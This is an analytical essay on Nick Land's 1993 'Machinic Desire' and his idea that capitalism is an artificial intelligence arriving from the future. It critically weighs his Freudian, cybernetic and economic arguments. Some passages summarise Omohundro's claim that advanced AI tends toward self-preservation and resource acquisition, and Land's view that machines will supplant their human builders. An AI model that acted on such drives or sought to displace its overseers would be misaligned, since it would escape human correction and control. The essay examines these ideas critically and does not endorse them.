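# Nick Land's "Machinic Desire" (1993) and the idea of capitalism as an artificial intelligence from the future

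## The essay, its author and the ideas it builds on

"Machinic Desire" is an essay by the English philosopher Nick Land about desire, technology and capitalism. The journal *Textual Practice* published it in 1993 (volume 7, number 3, pages 471–482). Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier reprinted it in *Fanged Noumena* (2011, pages 319–344), their collection of Land's writings from 1987 to 2007. In its central sentence, Land describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by "an artificial intelligent space". He uses almost none of these words in their ordinary sense. He took his vocabulary from a 1972 French book on capitalism and schizophrenia, Freud's late theory of the drives, and cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by reacting to their own output.

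In 1993 Land was about thirty and taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he was a lecturer from 1987 until he resigned in 1998. He had written a doctoral thesis on Heidegger, several articles on Kant and a book on the French writer Georges Bataille. According to the Brazilian translators of *Machinic Desire*, whose version appeared in 2025, the essay came two years before Land and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, the Warwick collective that later made his name outside philosophy. In his doctoral thesis, *The genealogy of Nick Land's anti-anthropocentric philosophy*, Stephen Overy (2015) places the essay in the middle of Land's development, after his attacks on traditional metaphysics and before his experiments with number and code. Of the essay's 26 footnotes, fifteen cite Freud, nine cite the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and his co-author Félix Guattari,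 and none cites an economist, though capital is half the subject.

Land's essay in *Fanged Noumena* begins with the opening of *Blade Runner*, Ridley Scott's 1982 film about replicants, manufactured humans who have escaped to Earth. At the Tyrell Corporation, which builds them, an examiner watches a suspect's eye for the missing pupil response that would identify him as a replicant. "Tell me about your mother," says the examiner, and the suspect shoots him through the wall. The opening also works as a joke, because a security officer is asking the psychoanalyst's stock question. Land follows the scene with a one-word paragraph, "Cyberrevolution", and then, still on page 319, begins to treat the replicants as real. He writes that in the near future they will come out of their camouflage and "overthrow the human security system".

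Much of the essay is written this way, with a page on Kant next to an invented acronym and a slogan next to a quotation from Freud. The critic Mark Fisher, in a text that the blog This Cage Is Worms (2013) reposted, praised these "telegraphic tech-punk provocations" as a relief from theorists who seem to think that laboured prose proves hard thinking. But Land seldom marks where an image stops and a claim starts. Overy judges that by the mid-1990s nothing in Land's articles approached a traditionally structured argument. The 1993 essay still contains an argument that readers can reconstruct.

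### Desire as production

The word "machinic" comes from *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari's (1972) critique of psychoanalysis. They argue that philosophers since Plato have treated desire as a matter of acquisition, in which to desire something is to lack it and want to get it. Psychoanalysts inherited this view, holding that the patient lacks the real object and that desire produces only a fantasy of it. Deleuze and Guattari answer that what desire produces is real. "Desire does not lack anything; it does not lack its object." If it lacks anything, they argue, it lacks a subject, because desire belongs to no fixed person unless repression has created one.

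Deleuze and Guattari explain this by using "machine" in a special sense, to mean anything that cuts into a flow and draws part of it off. A mouth is a machine coupled to a breast, whose flow of milk it interrupts, and each machine is in turn a source of flow for the next. The chain doesn't need someone outside it to do the desiring. It also extends beyond the body, so they refuse to treat desire as private and the economy as public. They write that "social production is purely and simply desiring-production itself under determinate conditions". In their account, lack comes afterwards, when a dominant class organizes it amid plenty.

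Deleuze and Guattari insist that none of this is metaphor. But if every coupling of flows counts as desire, then saying that an economy desires means little more than that it connects things and makes things. Land relies on this wide definition, which doesn't imply any intention, though he writes in a way that constantly invites readers to infer one.

Land also frames the idea in Kantian terms. Kant held that experience depends on synthesis, the mind's activity of combining what the senses deliver, and he attributed that activity to a subject. On pages 321 and 322, Land attributes synthesis to matter itself, without a subject. The human person is one of its products, "a machine part", and thought is "something that matter can do". The unconscious in the essay is impersonal in this sense, and Land places the organism inside it, whereas Freud placed an unconscious inside each organism.

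Deleuze and Guattari's account of capitalism follows from the same picture. They claim that every society before capitalism coded the flows of desire, so that no flow went unregulated. Capitalism arose when two uncoded flows met, money in the form of capital and workers free to sell their labour, and money replaced the code. Anything can be given a price, and a price requires no shared belief. They call the resulting loosening of ties, customs and places deterritorialization. Its limit is the "body without organs", matter that no longer has fixed parts and functions. But in a counter-movement they call reterritorialization, capitalism also brings back states, nations and families, often in artificial forms, and its bureaucracies and police absorb a growing share of the surplus.

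Deleuze and Guattari write that capitalism "continually seeks to avoid reaching its limit while simultaneously tending toward that limit". Land keeps their terms, but on page 339 he defines capital by the loosening alone and attributes the re-imposing to its enemies. *Anti-Oedipus* also warns, as Land's essay does not, that the process must not become a goal in itself or run on for ever, because treating it that way produces the broken patient of the mental hospital.

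### Freud and the return to rest

Freud (1922) begins *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* with his long-held assumption that the mind registers a rise in excitation as unpleasure and a fall as pleasure, and so works to keep excitation low, or at least constant. Hunger, for example, is a tension, and eating removes it and brings the organism to rest.

Some behaviour does not fit the pleasure principle. Survivors of railway accidents and of the First World War kept reliving the disaster in their dreams. A boy of eighteen months, whose mother often left him for hours, made a game of throwing his toys out of sight, and acted out their disappearance far more often than their return. Freud inferred a compulsion to repeat that is older than the pleasure principle and independent of it. He then moved to what he called speculation, "often far-fetched", and proposed that a drive is a tendency in living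 matter to restore an earlier state. The earliest state is lifeless, so "the goal of all life is death". He contrasted this death drive with the sexual drives, which join cells together and prolong life. Land calls the death drive Thanatos and the sexual drives Eros.

Land also takes his picture of the organism from Freud's book and applies it to politics. Freud imagines the simplest living thing as a bubble of sensitive substance surrounded by energies that could destroy it. Its outermost layer dies, becomes partly inorganic and forms a shield that lets through only small samples of the outside world. The organism has no such shield against its own drives, which therefore reach it at full strength. Freud calls an outside excitation traumatic when it is strong enough to break through the shield. The pleasure principle then stops working until the organism has brought the excitation under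 control.

### Two kinds of feedback

A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as its input. By Land's definition, negative feedback "suppresses difference and seeks equilibrium", while positive feedback "reinforces difference and escapes equilibrium" (p. 330).

A thermostat is an example of negative feedback. If a room is 4 degrees too cold and the heating halves the error at each step, the error falls to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 degrees. After n steps it is 4 × (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. The room ends up at the same temperature even if the initial error is larger. A sum of 100 that grows by 10 per cent a step is an example of positive feedback. It rises to 110, 121 and 133.1, and after n steps it is 100 × 1.1ⁿ. Because each gain enlarges the base for the next, the sum passes 250 at the tenth step and 1,000 at the twenty-fifth. A small initial difference also grows. A sum that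 started at 101 would be ahead by 1 at first and by almost 11 after twenty-five steps.

Land calls the second kind "cyberpositive". On page 331 he rejects the view of positive feedback as "pure quantitative expansion". He says a runaway process crosses thresholds and turns into something for which the past offers no model. Growth alone does not imply this. A sum of money that grows by 10 per cent at each step is still a sum of money after a thousand steps, and most real processes of this type slow down when they run out of fuel, customers or room. Some do change in kind, as a chain reaction does when it becomes an explosion, but whether a given process will do so depends on its materials and cannot be inferred from the feedback loop alone.

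### How Land rewrites Freud

The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard had linked Freud to feedback before Land did. On pages 328 and 329, Land quotes a long passage from 1974 in which Lyotard describes a system that measures each disturbance against a reference value and then cancels it. Lyotard adds that Freud had the same model in mind for the psyche. Land accepts this, but objects that Lyotard has reduced feedback to its negative form. If the pleasure principle is negative feedback, and something lies beyond it, that something can be positive feedback. On page 331, Land writes that machinic desire is what psychoanalysts had noticed when they spoke of tendencies beyond the pleasure principle.

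This is close to a reversal of Freud. A drive to restore the lifeless state has a set point, the lowest one possible, so in cybernetic terms it resembles a thermostat set to zero. Freud considered whether any drives strive towards a condition never yet attained, but said he knew of no satisfactory example. The compulsion to repeat, which Land compares to addiction (p. 336), supports his reading better, because a recurring nightmare does not lower tension. But Freud saw such dreams as belated attempts to regain control, which makes them a kind of regulation.

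Land knows that he is reversing Freud. He says that Thanatos imitates ordinary desire, "but it is on its way somewhere else". On page 334 he complains that Freud pictured the inorganic as something stupid, a train crash or an exploding shell, and he thinks this is no longer convincing in an age of viral computer code. Viral code may be a reason to expect new sorts of intruder, but it is hardly a reason to think that the drive Freud inferred from nightmares and a child's game was one of them. Overy similarly complains that Land takes desire and drive from psychoanalysis as if both were settled concepts, when psychoanalysts had quarrelled over them for a century.

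Land treats trauma the same way. For Freud, the shield is breached simply by too much energy arriving too fast. On page 333 Land takes up Freud's words "invasion" and "breach", but says that "alien desires" come through the gap. To make this claim, he has to remove the difference between a drive, which rises from within, and a shock, which comes from outside. He does so by citing Freud's remark that mechanical shaking can cause sexual excitation, and concludes that drives are "from the start artificial". The standard English translation of Freud uses "instinct", while Land's quotations use "drive". This wording helps him because "drive" is also, as the Brazilian translators of *Machinic Desire* point out, the name of a computer's storage device.

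Freud used the term "projection" for treating an inner excitation as though it came from outside. He thought organisms do this because they are shielded only against stimuli from outside. A Freudian could describe Land's invader as a projection, and Land does not answer this objection in the essay.

### The human security system and the replicants

Land bases the two sides in his story on this rewritten Freud. On page 332 he calls Freud's organism "a little security system" and compares it to a miniature city-state. He finds the same design in the cell, the self, the family and the state, and names such structures pods, for "Politically Organized Defensive Systems". Together they make up the human security system. Its one law, he writes on page 320, is that "the outside must pass by way of the inside." An impersonal process may enter only after someone has translated it into a personal wish.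 His main example is the Oedipus complex, which turns whatever moves through people into a story about a mother and a father. The online publication Triple Ampersand (2025) describes the system as "a kind of negative cybernetics that always seeks balance".

Land contrasts it with the replicants, which copy themselves by means other than human reproduction and so do not depend on family or inheritance. He calls them "deadly orphans". On page 330 he combines all his pairs into one opposition, with reproducers, Eros, negative feedback and reterritorialization on one side and replicants, Thanatos, positive feedback and deterritorialization on the other.

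Land stipulates this alignment without arguing for it, and it does not always hold. His own list of positive feedback processes on the same page includes "schismogenesis", the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's word for a spiral in which each party's conduct provokes more of the same, or more of the opposite, from the other. An arms race, for example, escalates and escapes equilibrium, but it usually leaves both states with harder borders and larger armies. Loops of this kind build up the human security system, and Land's scheme has no place for them.

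Land gives one worked example of replicants supplanting what made them, taken from the origin of life. DNA is too complex to have appeared without natural selection, yet selection seems to need something like DNA to begin. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that clay crystals came first. In his account, the crystals varied, some copied themselves better than others, and in time they assembled components of DNA, which took over the copying and no longer needed the clay. Land reports this on page 335 and follows it with a passage by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought a second such change was under way in how information passes from one generation to the next. In Land's version, living things are now in the position of the clay.

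## The argument that capitalism is an artificial intelligence

On page 338 of *Fanged Noumena*, Land describes "what appears to humanity as the history of capitalism" as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". He adds that this space must assemble itself "entirely from its enemy's resources". Each phrase contributes to his argument, and paraphrases tend to leave part of it out.

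The phrase "what appears to humanity" is Kantian. Land treats everything historians of capitalism record, including merchants, mills, banks and strikes, as the way another process looks to the people inside it. He therefore doesn't need to dispute any fact of economic history, but hardly any such fact can count against him. "Invasion" is Freud's word for trauma. Whether anything can come "from the future" is a separate question about causation.

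The invader is a space, not a machine or a program. On page 326 Land denies that artificial intelligence will visit people in "some software engineering laboratory", and says instead that it is drawing people out towards itself. A space has no centre where the thinking happens, but its layout lets some things happen more easily than others. Markets and computer networks both fit this description, and Land moves freely between the two.

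The enemy in Land's argument is the human security system, which he calls the "macropod" at its largest scale. On page 339 he describes a "techno-economic intelligence at war with the macropod". The enemy's resources are the savings, labour, schooling, laws and appetites that people built up for their own purposes. The invading intelligence has nothing else to work with, so an observer would see only people trading and building.

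Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a reposted magazine profile, paraphrases the "space" in Land's sentence as an artificial intelligence that came back in time, and the "enemy" as mankind. A summary quoted by Carrigan (2021) compares the idea to Skynet, the hostile computer of the *Terminator* films. The Dangerous Maybe's *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence* reads capitalism as the process that brings superintelligence about. This is closer to Land's wording, in which the history of capitalism is the invasion, not the invader. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that the identity in his title had been his one guiding question for twenty years. A teleological identity means that the two share an end point, so they can still differ now.

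Land's thesis rests on four claims, which he never sets out in order: that capitalism is a runaway process that redesigns itself, that its markets think, that it remakes human wants, and that people can build their own replacements.

### Growth that rebuilds its own machinery

Land had worked out his account of runaway processes in his 1992 article "Circuitries". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and his followers treated runaway growth as a fault. Land quotes one of these followers, Kenneth Sayre, who held that unchecked positive feedback destroys the system in which it occurs. Land answers on pages 297 and 298 that they had confused two kinds of circuit. A short-range runaway circuit spreads change in a burst and then burns out. A long-range circuit also alters the machinery that drives it, so whatever survives the process is "something redesigned".

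A sum of 100 that grows at a fixed 10 per cent per step reaches 133.1 after three steps. It passes 200 at the eighth step, 400 at the fifteenth and 800 at the twenty-second, so each doubling takes about as long as the last. If the output improves the machinery, and the return rises from 10 to 12 to 14 per cent, the sum grows to 110, 123.2 and 140.4. If the return keeps rising by two points a step, the sum after n steps is 100 × 1.10 × 1.12 × … × (1.08 + 0.02n). It then passes 200 at the sixth step, 400 at the ninth and 800 at the twelfth.

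The argument depends on those two points. If each improvement adds half as much as the one before, the return climbs from 10 to 12, 13 and 13.5 per cent but never reaches 14, and growth approaches ordinary compounding. Land gives no measurements to show whether capitalism's improvements shrink in this way. His examples of long-range circuits are Nietzsche's will to power, Freud's death drive and the "dissipative structures" of the chemist Ilya Prigogine, which are patterns such as convection cells that last while energy flows through them. None of these examples is an economy, and a convection cell doesn't redesign itself.

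In the interview *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Vincent Lê gives a more convincing mechanism. Competition forces producers to put most of their profit into better means of production, because those who spend it on themselves fall behind. Better means of production bring more profit, which is reinvested in the same way. This is a good reason to expect redesign, but not to expect each improvement to be as large as the last.

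*Escape Velocities* (Williams, 2013) reports a more technical objection from the philosopher Reza Negarestani. He argues that Land's runaway growth depends on computation, which proceeds in separate steps and rounds off its measurements. A computer therefore cannot exactly follow natural processes, which are continuous and can magnify the smallest difference. But growth doesn't require exactness, and the sums above also proceed in steps. Land's machinery also includes people and factories as well as computers.

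### Markets as intelligence

A virus can spread and mutate without thinking, so Land needs a further claim about markets. He calls them the "immanent intelligence" of the infrastructure (p. 340). "Infrastructure" is the Marxist term for a society's productive base, and by "immanent" Land means that the intelligence lies in production itself rather than in a planner above it. He argues that removing markets from an economy would be like freeing workers from false beliefs by cutting out the brain's cortex.

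Prices make this plausible. When a copper mine closes, the price of copper rises, and plumbers on another continent switch to plastic pipe without having heard of the mine. Land adds on page 338 that the price system joins two kinds of calculation, "technical and economic implementability". The price of a turbine, for example, depends on both an engineer's judgment of whether it will work and an investor's judgment of whether it will be profitable. A share price also includes an estimate of profits from products that nobody has invented yet, which is roughly what Land means by a "place-holder for the unknown".

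The economist Friedrich Hayek described markets as an order that nobody designs, and Land tells Lê that he finds Hayek's instincts closest to his own. Lê points out that another Austrian economist, Ludwig von Mises, rejected the idea that the market is an autonomous machine, because he thought it emerged from human choices and could be reduced to them. Miners and plumbers do make every decision in the copper example, but that doesn't settle the matter, since a brain also consists of cells that can't understand its thoughts.

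A harder problem is that a thermostat also processes information, and nobody thinks it has a mind. Williams reports a version of this objection from Brassier, one of Land's two editors, who argues that if thought is just one of the things matter does, then everything thinks a little, and Land cannot explain what makes reasoning valid rather than just an event. For example, a price may turn out to be too high, but someone has to judge that it was a mistake.

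Markets also lack the unity of a mind. 421's *Nick Land* quotes a later text in which Land writes that capital is "essentially capitals, at war among themselves". Natural selection is the best comparison. Rival firms try different methods, the losers close, and workable solutions accumulate without anyone planning them. A market can be intelligent in this sense without having a mind, and "intelligent space" is a reasonable name for it.

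In his 2014 talk, Land relies on the same likeness. He compares the spontaneous order of markets to the biologist Stuart Kauffman's randomized circuits and to simple robot parts that produce unplanned behaviour when assembled. The vocabulary that economists and engineers share here shows at most that markets and thinking machines work in similar ways. It doesn't show that they are converging, which is Land's thesis.

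### Addiction, greed and money

Natural selection has no aims, so Land still has to explain why markets would lead to anything other than what their customers want. His explanation begins with addiction (pp. 336–338), which he says doctors define as an artificial desire. A substance from outside the body becomes part of a loop that makes the person want more of it.

He finds the same pattern in the pursuit of wealth. Land thinks that explaining this pursuit by greed, as people usually do, turns an impersonal process into a fault of character. Someone who owns 10 billion dollars and strives to double it cannot eat, wear or live in the difference. Land calls such a person a "capital expansion servo-mechanism" and asks what could be more disinterested. The image is slightly off, because a servo-mechanism corrects errors by negative feedback. But the observation is good, since it is hard to name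 a personal want that the second 10 billion would satisfy.

In Land's account, money suits this role because of "what it can melt, not what it can obtain". It lets people turn anything they own into something else, such as a house into shares or an inheritance into a business. Capital spreads like a virus through hosts "whose desires it reprograms". On page 339, Land dismisses the old question of whether people want capitalism, because it assumes that their wants are independent of capitalism. Carrigan quotes Mark Fisher's description of the result as a "purposiveness without purpose".

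Markets, however, supply only what someone will pay for. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack objects that production is a means to an end. People eat to live, and they produce to escape hunger and gain time for other things. A firm that makes what nobody buys will close, even if its owners are addicted to growth. Land can answer that people buy what advertisers have taught them to want, which is often true, but much less so for food, warmth and company.

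Years later Land found another reply in the work of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In a blog post that Pollack quotes, Land lists the "basic drives" that Omohundro expected in almost any advanced AI: self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. A system that plays chess and a system that designs drugs have different goals, but both do better if they stay switched on and get more computers. Companies as different as a bakery and an arms manufacturer likewise have to survive, cut costs, find capital and improve their methods.

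Most people who use Omohundro's idea treat these drives as means to other goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a view he calls the orthogonality thesis. Land rejects this view. He holds that the drives are the only real purposes, and that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning the overgrowth of something that began as a means. He uses this to argue that a sufficiently intelligent process, capitalism included, will end up pursuing its own growth and intelligence.

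Land's account of where values come from weakens his argument. Kindness may have begun as an aid to survival, but many people now value it for its own sake, and it isn't on Omohundro's list of drives. Omohundro also starts from an agent that already has a goal, and the dispute is about whether capitalism is such an agent. A weaker version of the argument doesn't require an agent. Firms that neglect accumulation disappear, so the firms that remain behave as if accumulation were their goal. This explains a good deal of corporate conduct, but the surviving firms still need somebody to pay them, so the economy could escape human wants altogether only if it ran without people.

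### Clay, carbon and machines

Land uses Cairns-Smith's hypothesis about clay and DNA to show that builders can become unnecessary to what they build. In the Moravec passage he quotes on page 335, the carbon molecules at first relied entirely on the crystals, but needed them less as the molecules took over more of the copying. This early dependence did not protect the crystals from being replaced, and the replacement involved neither hostility nor a plan. The hypothesis also explains why the invader in the central sentence works with "its enemy's resources", since the first DNA had only what the clay supplied.

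Nobody observed these events, and the hypothesis could be false. If it is true, it provides one case of a builder being displaced, which shows that displacement is possible but not that it is likely. The carbon molecules could also copy themselves, whereas Land admits in "CyberGothic" (1998) that even highly complex machines lack an "autonomous reproductive system" and so live in "parasitic dependence" on human society (p. 353). He could reply that the carbon molecules were once in the same position.

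Unlike clay, however, workers can resist. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2026) presents the rise of AI as the latest stage of a long struggle between capital's drive to automate, workers' resistance to exploitation and society's search for autonomy. If he is right, machines take the forms they do partly because people have fought over them. The process then has no single direction of its own, and its outcome depends on who wins that struggle.

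### The call for more markets

Land concludes on page 340 that political revolution "must therefore" move away from socialist regulation and towards "ever more uninhibited marketization". The "therefore" is doubtful, because his claims describe what is happening, not what anyone should do about it. On the next page he writes that the forces of production "are going for the revolution on their own", in which case nobody needs to press for it. He could still want it to come sooner, but he would then have to say why intelligence matters more than the people it replaces, and he gives no argument for that in the essay.

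Some readers on the left admired Land anyway. In "Terminator vs Avatar", which This Cage Is Worms quotes, Fisher attacks academic Marxists who write about conflict without expecting anyone to give up a bourgeois life. He praises Land for insisting that a theory has to do more than represent the world.

Williams objects that capitalism rebuilds traditional institutions as it dissolves them. The governments of Thatcher and Reagan deregulated markets while they promoted Victorian ideas of family and religion. He argues that technology has come to support the individual self that Land expected it to erase, and that people can hope for slightly better gadgets at best. He also accuses Land of confusing speed with acceleration, because capitalism moves fast but within fixed rules. In terms of the sums above, it stays at 10 per cent. Williams's forecast about gadgets now looks wrong, and Land tells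 Lê that large language models make his own earlier despair about capitalism look overstated. But progress in AI doesn't refute Williams's point about families, churches and nations.

Land had once held a similar view. Mackay and Brassier explain in their introduction to Land's collection that his early work described capitalism as a compromise in which trade loosened ties of kinship and nationality, while the family and the nation state limited this. He took apartheid as the model because it drew workers into the labour market while keeping them at a distance.

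By January 1993, in the article "Making it with Death", Land had grown impatient with caution about dissolving social structures. Deleuze and Guattari had warned in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) that people who do this too quickly may end in collapse or self-destruction, and they described National Socialism as suicidal. Land replies that the Nazis worshipped order, race and effort, and were the people least willing to let go of anything (pp. 284–286). This is a fair description of Nazi ideals, but it doesn't address the possibility that a sudden collapse of institutions gives such movements an opportunity.

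Land's general answer to evidence of reterritorialization is that capital is "not an essence but a tendency" (p. 339), and that critics have only ever met "proto-capitalism" (p. 340). Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, quotes a parallel passage from Land's book on Bataille, which says that capitalism has never existed "as an achieved system" because political intervention has always restrained competition. This answers one kind of objection, because the existence of tariffs and welfare states doesn't refute a tendency to dissolve them, just as a parachute doesn't refute gravity.

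But nobody has observed capitalism without a state, whereas physicists can measure gravity without the parachute. If every obstacle counts as something foreign to capital, no observation could show that the tendency is weak. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic against Land, objects in general to positions that make themselves immune to reasons, and that objection applies here.

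The obstacles may also be part of capitalism itself. Owners need courts to enforce their contracts, and firms lobby for patents and protection. Lê reminds Land that, for Deleuze and Guattari, states, nations and families always return. Land answers that Deleuze and Guattari have "zero authority" for him. Later in the same conversation, he calls containment the other side of capital's acceleration. He also says that ordinary property exists by permission of a political authority, and that a theory of real capitalism must explain how capital defends itself.

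In that interview, Land traces capitalism's origin to northern Italy, where rival city-states could not agree on common restraints and military engineers could offer their inventions to one state after another. In his account, capital escaped control because human security systems competed, and it still relies on them to guarantee its property. The 1993 essay's division between capital and its enemy cannot account for this competition or reliance.

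## What "from the future" can mean

Land claims that the intelligence assembling itself out of markets acts on the present from the future. On page 326 of *Fanged Noumena*, he writes that artificial intelligence is "already lurking, in the future", and that control circuits "passing through outcomes yet to come" guide the drives. These circuits, he adds, frustrate "both mechanical and teleological interpretation". He calls the end state of human history an artificial death and equates it with the body without organs. In his account it is "virtually efficient" for as long as history lasts, so it has effects before it arrives.

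A mechanical explanation explains later states by earlier ones, as when one billiard ball strikes another. A teleological explanation appeals to a purpose, as when someone walks to the station to catch a train. Feedback seems to fall between the two. A thermostat set to 20 degrees steers a cold room towards a temperature the room doesn't have yet, without having a purpose of its own. But the target already exists as the position of a dial, and the thermostat responds only to the current gap between the room's temperature and that setting. The runaway processes that interest Land have no such setting, so if one is heading for a particular outcome, something else has to determine that outcome. Land thinks the virtual does this.

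### The virtual

Land takes the term "virtual" from Deleuze, whose metaphysics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilles Deleuze*, replaces possibility with virtuality. People usually picture a possible thing as a real thing that lacks only existence, such as a house nobody has built. According to Moioli's *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso* (2020), Deleuze considered the virtual real but not actual, and counted it as part of every real object. For example, pure water in a bottle can stay liquid at 5 degrees below freezing. The bottle contains no actual ice, but the water's readiness to freeze, which doesn't resemble ice, is a fact about it now, and a sharp tap can make it freeze.

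Land changes what "the future" refers to. In "CyberGothic" he calls the virtual future "the abstract motor of the actual" (p. 357), rather than a present that has yet to happen. On this view, the intelligence is already operating as a tendency in the present.

The difficulty is that everything that makes the water ready to freeze is already in the bottle, and a physicist can describe that readiness without mentioning the ice it will become. Deleuze's virtual exists alongside the present, and in *Cinema 2*, the book Land quotes on this page, Deleuze connects it mainly with memory and the past. In "Machinic Desire", Land moves it to the future without giving an argument for doing so.

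### Backward causation

Journalists often take the phrase "from the future" at face value. In *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona reads the central sentence as describing "retro-causality", in which later events cause earlier ones. Spike's magazine column *Nick Land November* says Land claims that AI is "an evil agent from the future", though the columnist adds that nobody has to take this literally. Epoch Magazine more carefully says that Land scrambles the common assumptions that causes precede effects and that the future is open.

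Land gives the literal reading some support. He writes that addiction "comes out of the future" (p. 337), and in "Circuitries" he writes of "an infection by the future" (p. 315). At the end of "Circuitries", he asks how it would feel to be smuggled back from the future to subvert the conditions that produced it, which is close to the plot of *The Terminator*. But in "Machinic Desire" he never describes an event causing an earlier one. Moioli reports that in *Templexity* (2014), a short book about time, Land repeatedly disowns naive ideas of time travel. Moioli instead suggests the word "sur-causation" for an influence that reaches events from the virtual rather than by travelling backwards along a line.

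If Land did mean backward causation, the historical record should contain something that earlier causes cannot explain, such as a working circuit diagram in a Venetian ledger of 1494. Land offers no such evidence, and if the invader uses only its enemy's resources, the record would look the same with or without an invasion.

Physics doesn't settle the question against Land. Moioli cites the philosopher Huw Price, who argues that the basic laws of physics do not distinguish past from future and that time's apparent direction reflects the human point of view. Price's argument makes backward causation harder to dismiss as nonsense, but it isn't evidence that capitalism is an example of it.

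Land made a different argument, based on physics, in a 2013 blog post that Moioli quotes. Entropy, a measure of disorder, increases in the universe as a whole, and physicists use that increase to tell the future from the past. Living things and machines reduce entropy locally. Land infers that time runs backwards in such places, and that people live in a bubble of reversed time. The inference fails for a refrigerator, which lowers the entropy of the food inside it, yet milk kept there still sours with age. Total entropy also still rises. If the refrigerator draws 100 joules of heat from food at 275 kelvin, the food's entropy falls by 100/275, or 0.36 joules per kelvin. If the motor uses 30 joules, the refrigerator releases 130 joules into a kitchen at 295 kelvin and raises the entropy there by 130/295, or 0.44 joules per kelvin, which is more than the food lost.

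### Convergence

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. You can predict this from the bowl's shape without knowing where the marble started, and in hindsight the resting place explains the marble's path better than the details of its release. Scientists call such an end state an attractor. Gravity and the bowl exert all the forces on the marble at each moment, so the attractor doesn't pull it from the future.

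Land comes close to this idea in "Teleoplexy" (2014), an essay first published in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#*. He starts from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's account of capital as a detour, in which people consume less now and use what they save to make better tools. Land argues that, over time, the tools come to serve mainly to make more tools, in a circuit that ends by "making the machine its own end". He calls this twisted form of purpose "teleoplexy". The process has a direction, and in hindsight people can read each stage as a step towards machines that improve themselves.

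He also says that teleoplexy is indistinguishable from "teleonomy", the biologists' term for features that look purposeful although nobody intended them. A bird's wing seems made for flight because ancestors that flew better left more offspring, so the explanation lies entirely in the past. If capitalism is purposeful only in this way, nothing reaches it from the future. Land mentions "the topology of time" in the same paragraph, which suggests he hadn't given up the stronger claim, but he doesn't argue for it there.

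Convergence is more than ordinary causation described backwards when many different starting points lead to the same end, as they do in the bowl. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, and farming began independently on several continents. But industrial capitalism spread across the world from one region, so nobody can compare separate cases to see whether they all lead to artificial intelligence.

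Land also weakens the case himself. He writes that the future of runaway processes "derides all precedent" (p. 330), so it is hard to see how he could know where this one ends. In "Teleoplexy" he concedes that the expected end, a "Techonomic Singularity" in which machines take over their own improvement, might never come. A state could stop it, for example, or people could in the name of a "friendly AI". If either did, the history of capitalism up to that point would have been the same, so the end state cannot have been one of its causes.

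### Self-fulfilling expectation

Some ideas about the future help bring it about. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit later called these ideas hyperstitions, and Moioli summarizes the unit's definition of a hyperstition as a piece of culture that makes itself real through fictions. In a 2009 interview that Moioli cites, Land gave financial speculation as an example, because even a false rumour can devastate a market.

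Suppose a factory costs 100 to build. It will be worth 150 if other firms build too, because they will supply its parts and buy its products, and 60 if none do. If a firm puts the chance of the others building at p, the factory's expected value is 150p + 60(1 − p), or 60 + 90p. This is more than 100 only if p is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The firm therefore builds if it puts the chance at 50 per cent, which gives an expected value of 105, but not if it puts it at 40 per cent, which gives 96.

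If all the firms reason in this way, a rumour that raises their estimate from 40 to 50 per cent makes all of them build, and each ends up with a factory worth 150. Without the rumour, none of them builds, and a firm that built alone would lose 40. Optimism and pessimism each bring about the conditions that confirm them.

Every cause in this story lies in the present. If an earthquake destroyed all the factories the day before they opened, the boom would never come, but the rumour, the loans and the building work would still have happened. Belief in the boom is also not always enough to make building worthwhile. If a factory were worth only 90 when the others build, a firm certain of the boom would still lose 10 by building.

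Land describes the general mechanism well in "Teleoplexy". Investors buy and sell claims on future earnings, so values that do not yet exist "acquire a power of command" over what people do now. "Machinic Desire" hints at this with the remark that prices introduce "the future as an abstract magnitude" (p. 338). Spike gives a current example, in which the chip maker Nvidia invests in OpenAI, whose models will run on Nvidia's chips, so each company's spending gives the other a reason to spend. The expectation of powerful AI thus helps pay for its development, but the models also do useful work, so belief is only part of this loop.

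Moioli insists that a hyperstition differs from an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a superstitious athlete's fear of an unlucky date that leads to a poor performance. His example of a hyperstition is William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, whose "cyberspace" resembles the later World Wide Web. Moioli admits that there is no proof that the web's developers drew on Gibson, and says that the novel counts as an ancestor only in retrospect. But the athlete's fear is a better example of an idea that has effects, because if the novel didn't influence the developers, it didn't help make cyberspace real, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

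### What remains of the invasion

Convergence, with the end state understood as virtual, fits Land's wording best. He says that people are "being drawn out" to artificial intelligence (p. 326), and that technology and capital are "virtually guiding" human desires towards machines that replicate without biology (p. 338). Self-fulfilling expectation fits less well, because it depends on what people believe will happen. Land calls machinic desire "efficient and not aspirational" (p. 327), and in "Meltdown" (1994) he says that access to the virtual future is "not remotely a question of hope, aspiration or prophecy" (p. 452). A defender of this second reading could answer that a price can carry an expectation without anyone hoping for anything, as when one trading program reacts to another. This would reconcile the factory with page 338, but hardly with an intelligence that is already lurking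 somewhere.

Only backward causation would make this an "invasion" in the full sense, and there is no evidence for it. The better-supported readings fit the word poorly, because an invader comes from outside and a tendency of the present economy is already inside it. If capitalism converges on artificial intelligence, Land can say that history has a direction that the people in it did not choose. This is a serious claim, and Marx made similar ones without mentioning the future. If the future acts only through people's expectations, the people supposedly being invaded cause the invasion themselves, and either of the two futures in the factory example could come true.

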